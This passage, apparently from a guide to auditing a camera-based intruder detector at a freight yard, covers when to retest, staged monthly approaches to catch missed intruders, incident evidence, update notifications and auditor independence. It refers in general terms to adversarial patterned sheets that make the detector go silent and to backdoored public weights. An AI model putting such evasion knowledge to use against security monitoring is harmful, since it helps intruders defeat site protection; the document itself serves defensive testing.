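| Stronger video compression | Compress the saved test videos in the same way and compare the scores | If scores fall or detections disappear |
| New alarm rule or threshold | Apply it to the saved scores from every band | If any approach changes from alarm to silence |
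| A different site | Review the scope, distances, light and likely attackers | Always |
| A newly published attack | Build a sheet with it and try it on a copy of the system | If it beats the old sheets |

With the saved scores, some of these checks take very little work. If the operator raises the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the auditor can count the old approaches whose highest score fell between those values. Saved videos are less useful when the camera changes, because the new camera would have recorded different images.

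A new attack can invalidate the result even if nothing at the yard has changed. The operator can't follow every paper, so the report should also have an expiry date. A year seems reasonable for a detector built on public weights, with an earlier review if those weights turn out to contain a backdoor or if the fine-tuned weights leak.

### Monitoring, incidents and disclosure

Ordinary monitoring counts alarms, so it can't show how many intruders the system missed. To check for misses, the operator can stage a few approaches each month. With five approaches a month, a system whose silent rate has risen from 2% to 20% will stay silent at least once in about two months out of three. At the original 2%, this would happen in about one month out of ten. One silent approach is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of a decline. A gradual drop in the detector's scores for employees who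 walk past each day, for example from 0.9 to 0.7, can give an earlier sign.

After a break-in, staff should save the video before the system records over it, along with the model's scores, the settings and the checksum of the weights. If the intruder dropped a patterned sheet, the guards should keep it so the auditor can test the real pattern. Staff should also report failed attempts, because a person caught with a strange coloured sheet is evidence that at least one attacker thinks the method is worth trying.

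The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The rules for fully automated vehicles already list events to report while the vehicles are in service, and Régnier and colleagues reproduce that list. The yard's operator probably has no such legal duty and should agree with the supplier on who reports what.

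That agreement should require the operator and the maker to notify each other. The operator tells the maker about a successful attack and sets a date for a reply. The maker tells the operator before an update changes the model, the image processing or the default threshold. Otherwise, an automatic update could replace the audited detector without the operator knowing. If the maker doesn't respond to a serious finding, the operator has to assume that no repair is coming and make the deployment decision on that assumption.

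### The auditor's independence

An auditor who wants more work from the freight-yard operator has a reason to look for faults in the four silent runs and discard them. An auditor who also sells defences may instead exaggerate a weakness, then retest the repaired system too leniently.

The contract can reduce conflicts of interest. The auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the verdict, and the company that repairs the detector shouldn't run the retest. The operator may comment on a draft, but the auditor decides what the final report contains. The auditor should also disclose any financial links to the detector's maker, the operator and the suppliers of defences.

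An internal team can still do much of the work, because it knows the system and can test it more often than an outside company could. The team could run the monthly approaches and the digital attacks, while someone from outside chooses the final sheet, watches the counted approaches and decides whether the team may discard a run.
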